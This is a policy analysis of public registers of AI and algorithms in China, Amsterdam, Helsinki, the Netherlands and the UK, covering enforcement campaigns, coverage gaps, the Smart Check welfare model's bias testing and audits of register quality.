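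By 2026, Huawei had added a special check of generative AI filings and labels to its app store review, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a CAC notice on the state news agency's website. Two months later, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had tightened their vetting of developers and were rechecking apps already in their stores.

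These checks are the clearest public example of anyone using the filings after launch. Since apps have to display their model's number, a reviewer at Huawei can compare it with the official lists in a minute or two. The check shows only that a filing exists, so it works well for catching apps with no filing. An app that displays another company's genuine number would be harder to catch, unless the store also asks for proof of the developer's contract with that company.

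### The campaigns

Chinese regulators do much of their enforcement in campaigns that last a few months and have published targets. In November 2024 the CAC and three other agencies began a campaign on platforms' algorithms. Its targets included information cocoons, manipulated trending lists, pressure on delivery workers and charging some customers more than others.

The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 dealt with AI. The CAC launched the first, a three-month campaign, on 30 April 2025. Its opening phase covered illegal AI applications and labelling, and a later phase covered rumours and pornography (SLW's *China Launches Special Campaign*). In April 2026 the CAC launched a four-month campaign that added threats such as data poisoning, the planting of false material for models to learn from (MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks*, 2026). Between the two campaigns,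 officials penalised accounts that had posted AI-generated material without labels.

The national figures below come from the CAC, as reported by MLex (*Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*, 2025), TechNode (*China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content*, 2026), 新华网 and Xinhua.

| Action | AI products dealt with | Items removed | Accounts acted against | Was failure to file a stated target? |
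|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, April to June 2025 | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Nearly 3,700 | In Shanghai, yes |
| Unlabelled AI content, reported February 2026 | No figure | Over 543,000 | 13,421 | No |
| First phase, April to early July 2026 | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | Yes, first on the list |
| Second phase, reported September 2026 | Over 2,400 websites and apps | Over 5.6 million | Over 49,000 | No |

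Failure to file became a higher priority for regulators over the two years. In 2025 Shanghai's office targeted it as one of six violations, along with tools that undress people in photographs and unauthorised copies of faces and voices. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that the office told platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili to remove unauthorised AI products, and that about 2,700 AI agents had been removed by mid-June. Local offices probably count differently, because if Shanghai and the CAC counted in the same way, the city would account for roughly three quarters of the national total.

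In 2026 the CAC listed failure to file or register first among the problems it wanted to tackle nationally. But it did not break down the 14,000 products by violation, so the number it dealt with for lacking a filing could be a few dozen or several thousand. The verb in the notice, 处置 ("deal with"), could also mean anything from requesting changes to shutting a product down.

By the end of June 2026, fewer than 1,600 services and applications had completed the national filing or a local registration, so most of the 14,000 products cannot have had their own entry. Many may not have needed one, because the 14,000 include agents, which users can build in minutes on a large platform that has its own filing. The figures therefore don't show that the register lists only a tenth of what it should.

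The number of companies that came forward is better evidence that the campaign had some effect. 朱 and 吕 give totals of 868 filings and 530 local registrations at the end of April 2026, when the campaign was just starting. Compared with the year-end figures for 2025, that is about 54 completions a month from January to April. The totals in 国家网信办's November notice give an average of about 134 a month from May to October. Local registrations, the procedure that companies using someone else's model most often overlook, rose from about 24 to 71 a month. More companies were launching AI products during the same months, and some of these filings must have been under way before April, so the campaign explains only part of the increase. Still, an app store check that blocks unfiled products gives developers a strong reason to file, probably a stronger one than the small risk of a summons.

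The campaign also used complaints from the public. The CAC opened a channel for them, and Jiangsu's office set up its own for five kinds of violation, including data poisoning and missing labels. Beijing's office combined the platforms' own checks with regular patrols, technical screening and tips. The CAC has not published how many cases came from each source.

### What outsiders cannot see

Officials use a company's documents most fully in the review before launch. This review may well be the most effective enforcement in the system, because a model that answers badly never reaches the public in that form. Outsiders cannot observe the review, because the CAC publishes neither the assessments nor its objections.

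The public record contains very little sign that officials return to the filings after a product launches. None of the cases above began with an official finding that a product didn't match its filing, and none involved the cancellation of a false filing. The notices also contain no reference to a court judgment that relied on a filing, though regulators' notices would not be expected to cover litigation. A self-assessment could be useful evidence in a lawsuit because it records which risks a company knew about, but a claimant would first have to persuade a court to obtain it.

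The CAC also publishes only selected cases, which it calls "typical" and presumably chooses for their value as warnings. Its September 2026 list identifies companies only by province and line of business. Outsiders cannot check whether the Jiangsu company later filed, whether it appealed, or whether a larger competitor had done the same thing without punishment. Local offices sometimes name companies, as Chongqing's did in 2024, but not consistently enough to build a record of who gets caught.

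Regulators could add two pieces of information to the existing lists without revealing trade secrets. The date of each application would let outsiders calculate waiting times, and a yearly count of withdrawn applications would show roughly how often companies give up.

### Speech, users and industry

Sheehan and Du argued in 2022 that the registry "reflects and reinforces" the Communist Party's role as the final judge of what counts as a security risk. Nobody invites citizens to assess whether an algorithm is biased. Some early filings were for algorithms that find and remove illegal content, so the register partly lists censorship tools. The enforcement record since then mostly fits this view. In both AI cases of September 2026, the CAC described the danger as a "content security risk" and did not mention harm to any user.

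Zhang reads the rules differently. *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* (Zhang, 2023) argues that the government is actively trying to strengthen the AI industry, not hold it back. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) adds that the recent measures offer the Chinese public little protection but help the industry by signalling what the government wants and coordinating those involved. The lack of fines and the promise of a cheaper filing process support this reading. It is compatible with Sheehan and Du's because a government can be strict about political content and relaxed about almost everything else.

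The best evidence on the other side comes from the campaigns. Action against tools that undress people, cloned voices, impersonation and content that harms minors protects ordinary users, whatever else the regulator wants. But officials and platforms mostly find such abuses by monitoring content, and they could remove them without a register. The same is true of the chatbots that collected too much data and of the fake ChatGPT. Chinese regulators give users some protection, but most of the visible protection comes from other laws.

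The filing may benefit users more than the public record shows. The required tests also cover discrimination, privacy and health. Officials may have sent models back for giving dangerous medical advice or insulting people from a particular region, but only the companies and the CAC would know.

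## The city registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki

Amsterdam and Helsinki designed their registers for residents rather than for a regulator. The two cities launched the registers together on 28 September 2020, and The Next Web (2020) reported that they were the first cities to launch one. Saidot, a Finnish company that helps public bodies explain their AI, built both.

Helsinki's register began with four chatbots and the software that manages the city library's collection. Three of the chatbots answered questions about parking, pregnancy and health, and the fourth recommended books. *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020) lists three initial entries for Amsterdam, which covered checking parking, sorting residents' reports about public space, and helping inspectors decide which suspected illegal holiday rentals to investigate first.

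Ger Baron, Amsterdam's chief technology officer, told Silicon Canals that the city had picked systems for its register that were visible and affected everyone. The city aimed to list every algorithm, and Baron thought there weren't many yet. He didn't expect most residents to look, but he counted on the thousands of people in the local tech industry who would understand the entries. He also expected publication to force the city to keep its code in order.

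### The holiday-rental entry

Amsterdam was testing the holiday-rental model before the city had a register. *Amsterdam trials algorithm to track down illegal holiday lets* (Dutch News, 2020) reported the trial in February 2020, the same month a court ruled against SyRI, a national system for profiling suspected benefit and housing fraudsters. Legal experts took the ruling to mean that councils could still use algorithms if they were open about them and kept them limited.

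The entry is now in the national Dutch Algorithm Register under the title *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*. Amsterdam last changed it on 10 September 2025 and lists the model as out of use.

Owners may let a home for at most 30 nights a year, to no more than four people at a time, and must notify the city. Neighbours and rental platforms report suspected breaches, and the model estimates how likely each reported home is to be an illegal rental so that staff can start with the most likely cases. The model runs only when a report comes in, so it does not screen every home in the city.

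The data come from three sources. The population register supplies the occupants' names, dates of birth and moving dates. The buildings register supplies details such as floor area, number of rooms and whether the home is social housing. The city's case files from the previous five years add what inspectors found and whether the person who made the report was anonymous. The city does not explain whether names are used only to match records or also affect the risk estimate. This matters because a surname can hint at ethnic origin.

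Under the technical heading, the city describes a "random forest", a large set of decision trees whose estimates the model averages. Another method, SHAP, calculates how much each piece of data raised or lowered the estimate for a particular address. The city says it limited the depth of the trees to keep the model from memorising old cases. The passage on performance does not state how often the model was right.

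The entry covers human oversight in the most detail. An employee sees the SHAP overview, inspectors carry out a preliminary investigation and a visit, and colleagues discuss the file before anyone decides. The city acknowledges that the model substantially influences the order in which staff handle reports. To keep staff from trusting the model too much, the city appointed someone to monitor it, wrote work instructions and held workshops. Nothing in the entry suggests that the resident under investigation may also see the overview.

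The entry gives little information about risks. The city acknowledges that the model may move a report up or down the queue, and promises to evaluate the model continuously during a pilot before normal use. The city has since retired the model, but the entry still contains this promise and gives no results, end date or reason for stopping. It does not mention discrimination. Silicon Canals reported at the launch in 2020 that the register covered compliance with non-discrimination law, so this information may have been lost when the entry moved to the national format. The fields for considerations and for the type of impact assessment are empty.

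The contact listed is a shared email address. Someone whose home was visited by inspectors would know where to write, but not which official was responsible or how to object.

### Floridi's welcome and the reply

The philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the registers in an early editorial that presented the two cities as examples for others to learn from. Cath and Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort*, arguing that the registers left out the most contentious systems and gave residents no power to act on what they read. Wray (2022), in *Cities confront the challenges of algorithm transparency*, quotes their description of the registers as "unbearably light" and their warning that such efforts could amount to "ethics theatre".

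Douwe Schmidt, a data ethicist at the city of Amsterdam, partly conceded the point about omissions in 2022, saying that there were "a lot of hidden algorithms" in the organisation and that it was hard to find them all and explain them properly. Two years after the launch, the register had only seven entries, although Baron had aimed to list everything. But by then the city was not listing only harmless systems, since the seven included early detection of people at risk of poverty and a programme aimed at serious offenders.

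Helsinki's case is harder to judge. Its register also had seven entries in 2022, mostly chatbots and library services. Mikko Rusama, the city's chief digital officer, said that Helsinki had few uses of AI and that European privacy law strictly limited the sensitive ones. If he was right, the mundane entries accurately reflected the city's use of AI, but a reader cannot rule out selective listing without another count of the city's systems.

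Cath and Jansen's point about power has held up better. The holiday-rental entry lists a contact address but no route of appeal, and Helsinki invites feedback without committing to act on it. Floridi's optimism is easier to defend if the registers are only a first step, as officials in both cities described them.

### The registers in 2026

On 1 January 2025, Amsterdam merged its register into the national one, which it had helped to inspire. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026) gives efficiency and lower management costs as the reasons. Helsinki still runs its own site.

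| | Amsterdam | Helsinki |
|---|---|---|
| Entries at launch, September 2020 | 3 | 5 |
| Entries in December 2022 | 7 | 7 |
| Latest full count | 61 (September 2025) | 9 (September 2026) |
| In use | 45 | 8 |
| In development | 5 | None marked |
| Retired but still listed | 11 | 1 |
| Latest dated change | 13 July 2026, to the parking entry | No dates given |

The Amsterdam figures come from a count of the entries on the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page. The true total is a little higher because the city has since published at least one more entry, *Discharge advice tool*, which helps staff decide who qualifies for relief from municipal taxes.

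The longer list answers much of the criticism that contentious systems are missing. It includes a tool that compares faces to catch people registering under someone else's identity, software that deducts other income from welfare benefits, and dashboards on demonstrations and area bans. It also includes groundwater models and a system for locating lampposts, so readers need the risk labels to find the entries that matter.

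Those labels are not always reliable. The city describes a system for spotting rubbish from moving cameras as having a low impact, yet files it under "impactful algorithms". Of the 32 entries in that category, 11 name no impact assessment. Six of those 11 systems had been retired, but the other five, including the face-comparison tool, were in use. The city may have carried out assessments without recording them, so anyone looking for systems that had skipped this step would have to ask the city. Other fields have gaps too. The Dutch Algorithm Register entry for a model that looked for illegal passenger boats on the canals has nothing under human intervention, risk management or data.

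Amsterdam deserves credit for keeping retired systems on its register, so researchers can at least see that the city once used or tested them. These systems include the holiday-rental model, a model for detecting illegal subletting of social housing, and a tool for judging whether a business is viable.

Helsinki's register has changed much less. The City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki* lists eight chatbots and the library system. One chatbot, which answered questions about outdoor activities, is marked as no longer in use. Several of the others are simple by today's standards and use rules and prepared answers written by city staff.

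Helsinki's entries are undated, and some seem not to have been revised for years. The library system's entry, for instance, says it is still being introduced, although it arrived in May 2019. *City of Helsinki AI Register*, a list from 2021, includes separate chatbots for maternity clinics and health centres. Neither is on the current page, and a newer chatbot called Hester covers the same subjects. The city probably merged them, but unlike Amsterdam, it left no record of the old entries.

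In *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services*, the City of Helsinki says that its register shows all the AI systems in use and is constantly updated. But in March 2026 the City of Helsinki (2026) published principles for using AI in its communications, and none of the register's nine entries covers such use. The city may not count general writing tools as systems of its own. Even so, residents who took the nine entries for a full list would be mistaken about how the city uses AI.

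Neither city presents listing a system as a legal condition for using it. Pi and colleagues class the national register that now holds Amsterdam's entries as voluntary, so how complete those entries are depends mainly on the city's own policy and on how hard its staff press other departments to list their systems. By 2022, however, Amsterdam had a mandatory register of sensors in public space, which covered private companies as well as government, with exceptions such as police cameras.

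### Readers, feedback and changes

Both cities asked for comments, but neither seems to have published visitor numbers for its register or a count of the comments it received. Schmidt told Wray that Amsterdam had deliberately released an unfinished version so that academics and campaign groups could point out what was missing. He hoped this would break what he called a "mutual stranglehold", in which officials share only what they are sure of because they fear criticism, and researchers get frustrated because they see only finished work.

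Amsterdam later added dozens of entries, but the cause is unclear. An internal search for algorithms, pressure from national politics and comments from outsiders could all have contributed. Schmidt said that making the register had helped to convince more colleagues that the city should document its algorithms in a uniform way, and that doing so took a great deal of staff time. This influence on colleagues resembles the disciplining effect that Nieuwenhuizen saw in Dutch public bodies.

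Outside reviewers have been less impressed. According to Gemeente.nu, the region's audit office found that Amsterdam still paid little attention to fairness, both in its framework for managing algorithms and in practice. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) found that the country's ten largest municipalities, including Amsterdam, provided inadequate information about their algorithms. It assessed them under privacy law, which may require a municipality to explain more to the people whose data it uses than a general register entry does.

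### What suppliers have to provide

Amsterdam built the holiday-rental model itself, so its staff could describe the model's decision trees and data. For a supplier's product, the city can describe only what the supplier is willing to disclose. One of the register's first three entries covered software from an outside company, and it now includes a Salesforce chatbot and a PolyAI voicebot.

Amsterdam's purchasing terms require suppliers to provide the information that a register entry needs. The terms go back to a digital agenda from about 2017, which set conditions for the algorithms the city would buy. Later contracts also gave the city full ownership of all data generated in its projects. Schmidt called this "quite a big shock" for suppliers who were used to owning the data, and said that it helped the city escape dependence on a single company.

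Without such terms, agencies can withhold information about their systems by citing companies' trade secrets, as many did in Washington, D.C. As a result, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, could not compile a full list of the city's automated decision systems. It found at least 29, used by more than 20 agencies. Wray reports that these included tools for screening housing applicants and informing sentences for young offenders.

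A city can use the contract to settle the dispute over secrecy before it starts, while it can still buy from another supplier. Linda van de Fliert, an innovation officer who worked on Amsterdam's register, thought that a company should be able to explain what its algorithm does and how it affects people without giving away its "secret sauce". The contract does not guarantee that the supplier's answers are true, so the city also needs the right and the expertise to test the product.

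### Smart Check

Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, is the clearest test of whether Amsterdam's register influenced a decision. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, traces the model from design to cancellation.

Amsterdam's caseworkers check each application for welfare and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the first check, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors. Officials projected that it would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

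The model used 15 pieces of information, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and sent applications that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. It did not use gender or nationality, but it was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it could still reproduce the habits of the people who had carried them out.

The city therefore tested the model for bias. As its measure, it chose the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because this reflects who bears the burden of needless investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that a different measure could reverse the result. By the city's measure, the first version looked unfair to non-Dutch applicants, since it wrongly flagged 17.7% of them and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. But it looked unfair to the Dutch when only flagged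 applicants were counted, because 39.6% of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch.

To correct the first model, the city changed how much weight each past case had in training. It gave less weight to cases in which someone with a non-Western nationality had needed investigation, and more to cases in which such a person had not needed it. It did the opposite for people with Western nationalities. The correction worked on the test data but not in live use.

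| Who or what did the screening | Nationality: who was more often wrongly flagged | Sex: who was more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch applicants, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, on test data | Almost no difference | Men |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

The live pilot ran from spring to late summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Accounts of its other results conflict. According to the city's project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was barely better at finding applications that deserved one. Lighthouse's figures deserve more weight because it published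 them in detail, although the city ran the calculations on its own data and could not fully reproduce some of the city's earlier results.

The city submitted Smart Check to the register in spring 2023, shortly before the pilot. Its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness* (a machine-translated title), is better than most. It covers the kinds of data, the pilot plan and the steps at which staff take over, and it names three impact assessments and links to one. It also describes the model as fairer than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

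Tests before the pilot gave some support for both claims. The pilot undermined them, but they remain in the register entry. The city edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years after dropping the model, and the entry now has an end date and the status "out of use". It still includes the promise to decide after the pilot whether the new method is better for residents, but it doesn't include the decision.

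The people who objected to Smart Check learned about it without using the register. The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, heard about the model from city staff in autumn 2021. In March 2022 it called for an end to the project, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued the project but removed age and some other variables. Lighthouse Reports requested the documents and code in January 2023, and Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who was advising the city informally, saw the plan in February. The register entry was published after all of these events.

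Several bodies the city consulted, including its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, had approved the project, but De Zwart was not persuaded. He argued that correcting for one characteristic could leave the model unfair to people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect. In early November 2023, after the pilot ended, he recommended that the city stop the project.

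Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, did so later that month because the city could not rule out discrimination. The project team had wanted about another year to improve the model. Groot Wassink later told councillors that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The council agreed with his decision in April 2024.

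The pilot's bias test probably decided the matter, because it did not give him the assurance he had required. De Zwart's advice and the prospect of criticism in the council made it harder to give the team more time. The Participation Council had changed the model but could not stop it, and the journalists published only in 2025. Nobody involved is on record as citing the register entry as a reason. Knowing that the model would be public may have made officials more careful beforehand, but Amsterdam's testing began well before the entry appeared, so this effect is hard to separate from the influence of earlier Dutch scandals that officials remembered.

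Groot Wassink, who was responsible for the department that ran the pilot, stopped it without an order from a regulator or court. The city went back to screening by caseworkers. Its own analysis had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on that bias, but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.

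## The national registers of the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

The Dutch national register, which took over Amsterdam's entries in 2025, began with a motion in parliament in January 2021, after the childcare benefits scandal. Britain published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021, the year after a grading algorithm caused an uproar over school exams. Publishing entries was voluntary in both countries at first, and both governments later promised to make it compulsory. Britain now requires entries from central government as a matter of policy, while the Dutch government has postponed making this a legal duty.

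### The promise to make the Dutch register compulsory

The Dutch register opened in 2022. By early 2023 it held just over 100 algorithms from twelve organisations, Compact reported. In one motion, some MPs in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, objected that the register was not binding and that many algorithms were missing. On 15 February 2023 Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, promised that information on all government algorithms would be public by the end of the year. Registration was to become mandatory in later years.

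The work was far from finished when the deadline passed, and the register had 675 entries on 1 January 2025. Later that month, MPs asked the government to look into a legal duty. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025), the Dutch interior ministry, answered in September that it did not (yet) consider such a duty appropriate.

State secretary Van Marum, who signed the letter, was counting on other kinds of pressure. Ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, and the interior ministry was reworking its Algorithm Framework, a guide to the rules for government algorithms, so that independent auditors could check whether organisations followed it. An organisation's leaders would answer for the result first to their own council or board, and then to national regulators.

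Entries came in faster as the ministries' deadline approached. The monthly totals on the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) rose by 251 from September to December 2025, about 63 a month, and by only 27 a month from January to May 2026. Municipalities and other bodies also contribute to these totals, so part of the rise may have had other causes. Still, the deadline seems to have sped up registration for a few months, even though it carried no penalty.

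On 5 June 2026 the Dutch register had 1,450 entries and 513 affiliated organisations, though an organisation can be affiliated without having published anything. The interior ministry wants 1,600 entries by the end of 2026, according to Digital Government. That would take about 21 more a month, which looks achievable. Amsterdam had 69 entries, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43, while more than 100 of the country's 342 municipalities, including Maastricht and Dordrecht, had none. Andries Kok, a director at the association of Dutch municipalities, acknowledged in Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* that many municipalities were doing nothing, but he opposed a duty to register.

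### What Dutch organisations are supposed to list

The Dutch Algorithm Register covers algorithms, a broader category than AI. One entry describes how the health inspectorate decides which new care providers to look at first. New providers fill in a form, and a decision tree with fixed rules helps rank them. The inspectorate labels the algorithm "impactful" and lists a data protection impact assessment. A survey of AI systems might well omit this tool, although it affects which clinics and care homes an inspector contacts.

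The two most important categories, according to a ministerial letter in the papers of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, are category A, for high-risk systems as defined by the EU's AI Act, and category B, for other impactful algorithms. The letter describes the interior ministry as encouraging publication, which falls short of requiring it.

In 2025 the justice and asylum ministries used stronger language, telling the Tweede Kamer that they had found 32 algorithms and AI systems whose publication was obligatory, 22 of them in category B. The obligation came from promises to parliament, not from a law. The tax authority reported no systems in category A and 84 in category B. By mid-2025 it had dealt with 39 of the 84, combining some of them, and had published 35 entries, according to a finance ministry letter to the Tweede Kamer. The office that pays childcare benefit planned to publish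 its algorithms in 2026, a year after the rest of the ministry.

### The Court of Audit's count

Ministries drew up these inventories of their own systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit, an outside body, made the best-known attempt to measure coverage. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), it asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used. They reported 433, and only 5% of these were in the register.

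That figure makes coverage look worse than it was. Of the 433 systems, 167 were experiments and 141 had ended, which leaves roughly 120 in use. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* also notes that not every AI system had to be in the register. About two thirds of the systems mainly served internal work, such as turning speech into text or blacking out names in documents, and had no direct effect on the public. The table shows how much coverage varies with the group of systems counted. It assumes that all of the roughly 22 registered systems belonged to each group, so the last two percentages are upper limits.

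| Compared with | Number of systems | Share in the register |
|---|---|---|
| All systems reported | 433 | 5% |
| Systems in use | About 120 | At most 18% |
| Systems in use that directly affect the public, if they were a third of those in use | About 40 | At most 55% |

Even under the most generous of these assumptions, the register omitted nearly half of the systems that people had most reason to ask about.

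The court relied on what organisations reported, so it could not count systems that their managers had forgotten or did not regard as AI. Its count also did not include military and intelligence systems or staff's use of ChatGPT on their own initiative, according to NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024). The study left out simple rule-based algorithms, although they belong in the register if they are impactful.

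For more than half of the systems, organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. Most of the systems carried the label "minimal risk", but some of those labels were guesses. Van Noordt (2024), presenting the court's findings, quoted one organisation that had provisionally put relatively simple AI, and AI with no external impact, in the lowest category. The organisation expected to move some systems once it classified them properly.

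Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Netherlands Court of Audit, warned in the court's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) that government bodies assess their own risks and have an incentive to choose the lowest level, because fewer requirements then apply. Ministries promised to publish high-risk and impactful systems in the register first, so an official who rates a system too low also removes it from the group to be published first.

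For 35% of the systems in use, organisations did not know whether the system met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals beforehand. A longer register form would not help readers much in these cases, because the system's owner does not have the answer.

The count is now two years old, and the register has more than doubled since January 2025. The tax authority's internal list gives a partial update. By mid-2025, the authority had dealt with a little under half of the impactful algorithms on it. That is well above 5%, but the two figures measure different things, and the list leaves out any algorithms the authority failed to notice.

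### What the Dutch supervisor wants from the register

Since 2023 the Dutch data protection authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms that threaten fundamental rights. It argued in the *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) that public registration was the basis for oversight and for being open without waiting to be asked.

In early 2026, the Dutch data protection authority rated progress on registration and transparency as insufficient, as it had half a year before (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*). According to the authority, the public could look up only a selection of algorithms because registration was barely compulsory, if at all. It called on the new government to invest in the register and quickly require public bodies to register their algorithms. It also rated the legal powers for supervising AI systems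 as insufficient, and these too were behind schedule.

There is less sign that the data protection authority uses the existing entries to find cases. In *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (June 2026), the interior ministry described how supervisors deal with risk selection, the use of software to pick out files for closer checks. It wrote that the data protection authority and the national human rights institute can step in when they receive warnings or complaints, and had done so several times in recent years. The data protection authority also has a multi-year supervision programme at the tax authority, which covers the tax authority's risk-selection tools. The ministry did not mention any case that had started with a register entry.

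Suzie Kewal, who heads AI and algorithm policy at the interior ministry, told Digital Government that entries give regulators a starting point. That may become true as the register fills up, but for now a complaint is probably more useful to a regulator, because it comes from someone who says something went wrong.

### The British record

The British standard consists of a template and a public collection of completed records. It has two tiers. ArcKit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS)*, the manual for a software tool that drafts such records, describes the first tier as a jargon-free summary for the general public and the second as detailed technical information for specialists. If a department used a model to decide which benefit claims to check by hand, a claimant could read in the first tier what the model was for, and a researcher could find in the second what data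 it relied on and what part it played in the decision.

In February 2024 the government announced that all central departments would have to use the standard, and that it intended to extend the requirement to the broader public sector over time. In 2025 the requirement also took effect for arm's-length bodies, which carry out government work with some independence from ministers. For now, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages other organisations to complete records. Councils and police forces can therefore still choose whether to do so, although they make many of the decisions that affect people most directly.

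The requirement applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that interact directly with the public. A separate policy on scope and exemptions dates from December 2024, according to the Digital Government Hub's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* (2025). Officials may withhold information that could endanger health and safety, hamper law enforcement, harm someone's commercial interests or help people game the system. The commercial exemption could cover a lot, because suppliers tend to treat how their products work as secret. Amsterdam settled the question of secrecy in its purchasing terms, before it signed a contract.

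In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, criticised the pace of publication. It noted that only 33 records had appeared by January, almost a year after the announcement, and warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk.

The government then promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish records for all in-scope tools its departments had identified as of March that year. It did so, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. By spring 2026 there were 125 records, nearly four times as many as in January 2025, with more to come.

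The British promise to publish covered only tools that departments had identified, and it excluded the public bodies attached to those departments. A department that overlooked half of its tools could have kept the promise by publishing the other half. To work out what share of tools the 125 records cover, Britain would need a survey like the Dutch Court of Audit's, with an outside body asking each department which tools it uses.

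| | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Register opened in 2022 | Standard published in November 2021 |
| Latest count | 1,450 entries (June 2026) | 125 records (spring 2026) |
| Who should publish | Public bodies at every level | Central departments and arm's-length bodies; others only if they wish |
| Basis | Promises to parliament | Government policy |
| Penalty for a missing entry | None | None |

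The Dutch register has more than eleven times as many entries as the British one, in large part because many Dutch municipalities publish entries, while British municipalities have no duty to do so. Dutch municipalities that use the same software may also each publish an entry for it. British records are generally longer, so the two registers differ less in the amount of information than in the number of entries.

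### Why systems stay out

Nieuwenhuizen studied what shapes algorithm registers and what effects they have. She analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed people who fill the Dutch registers and people who might use them. She started from a dispute between scholars. Critics claimed that governments disclosed only politically harmless algorithms and gave information of little use for holding them to account, while optimists expected registers to make organisations more open and so increase trust.

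She largely agreed with the critics about disclosure, finding that public organisations are selective about what they reveal. Interviews are a good way to learn how officials decide what to disclose, but they cannot show how many sensitive systems are missing.

Ministries' letters to parliament give some of the reasons for gaps in the register, and embarrassment need not be the main one. The justice ministries withhold information if it would harm a criminal investigation, but they then keep an internal record of the system. The defence ministry is short of time, and Tuinman, the state secretary for defence, called the register valuable but wrote that operational effectiveness currently mattered more. That priority is understandable while there is war in Europe, but it means some entries will be late for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

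Officials may also leave a tool out of the register in good faith because they do not recognise that it belongs there. Researchers who studied risk selection for a network of Dutch public agencies warned that the agencies might not recognise all their risk selection tools as such, because the line between ordinary selection and selection by profile is hard to draw. The people affected by an omitted tool are unlikely to correct the mistake, since the agencies in the study did not mention risk selection in their decisions, though some were working on changing this.

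Purchased software causes similar problems. The central government's audit service, the Auditdienst Rijk, examined entries from ten national bodies in 2026. Five of the ten had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought, and two called this a blind spot, according to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026). It was not always clear whether an algorithm's developer or its user should register it, and the auditors advised the interior ministry to issue guidelines. Municipalities buy much of their software, so the problem is probably at least as common among them.

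### Box-ticking and internal control

Nieuwenhuizen judges registers to be a meaningful box-ticking exercise, which both criticises and partly defends them. The criticism is that officials fill in the form, publish it and carry on as before. Defenders reply that filling it in improves internal control.

Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights and ethics team, defended algorithm registers to Digital Government, saying that explaining how an algorithm works pushes an organisation to stay critical of it and keep checking it against the law. Kewal added that the important part is the conversation around an entry, including whether to stop using the algorithm. Compact argued, more practically, that an organisation that uses its register to manage its own risks has to keep it up to date, whereas one that only publishes for outsiders has less reason to.

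The defence is strongest on the first step, finding the algorithms. Compact observed in 2023 that many organisations struggled to draw up an inventory at all. Two years later, the tax authority told parliament it had 84 impactful algorithms, and the justice ministries had a list of 32. Parliament's demands for a fuller register prompted both inventories. With such a list, a manager can at least ask who is responsible for each algorithm.

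On the next step, thinking about what an algorithm might do wrong, the evidence is poor. The Auditdienst Rijk looked at 37 entries from its ten organisations. Administrative details were almost always in order, but most of the fields about substance fell short of the register's own standard:

- The field for considerations, where an organisation should weigh the case for and against an algorithm, contained almost nothing but advantages.
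- The field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of the entries.
- Outsiders could not follow a third of the entries.

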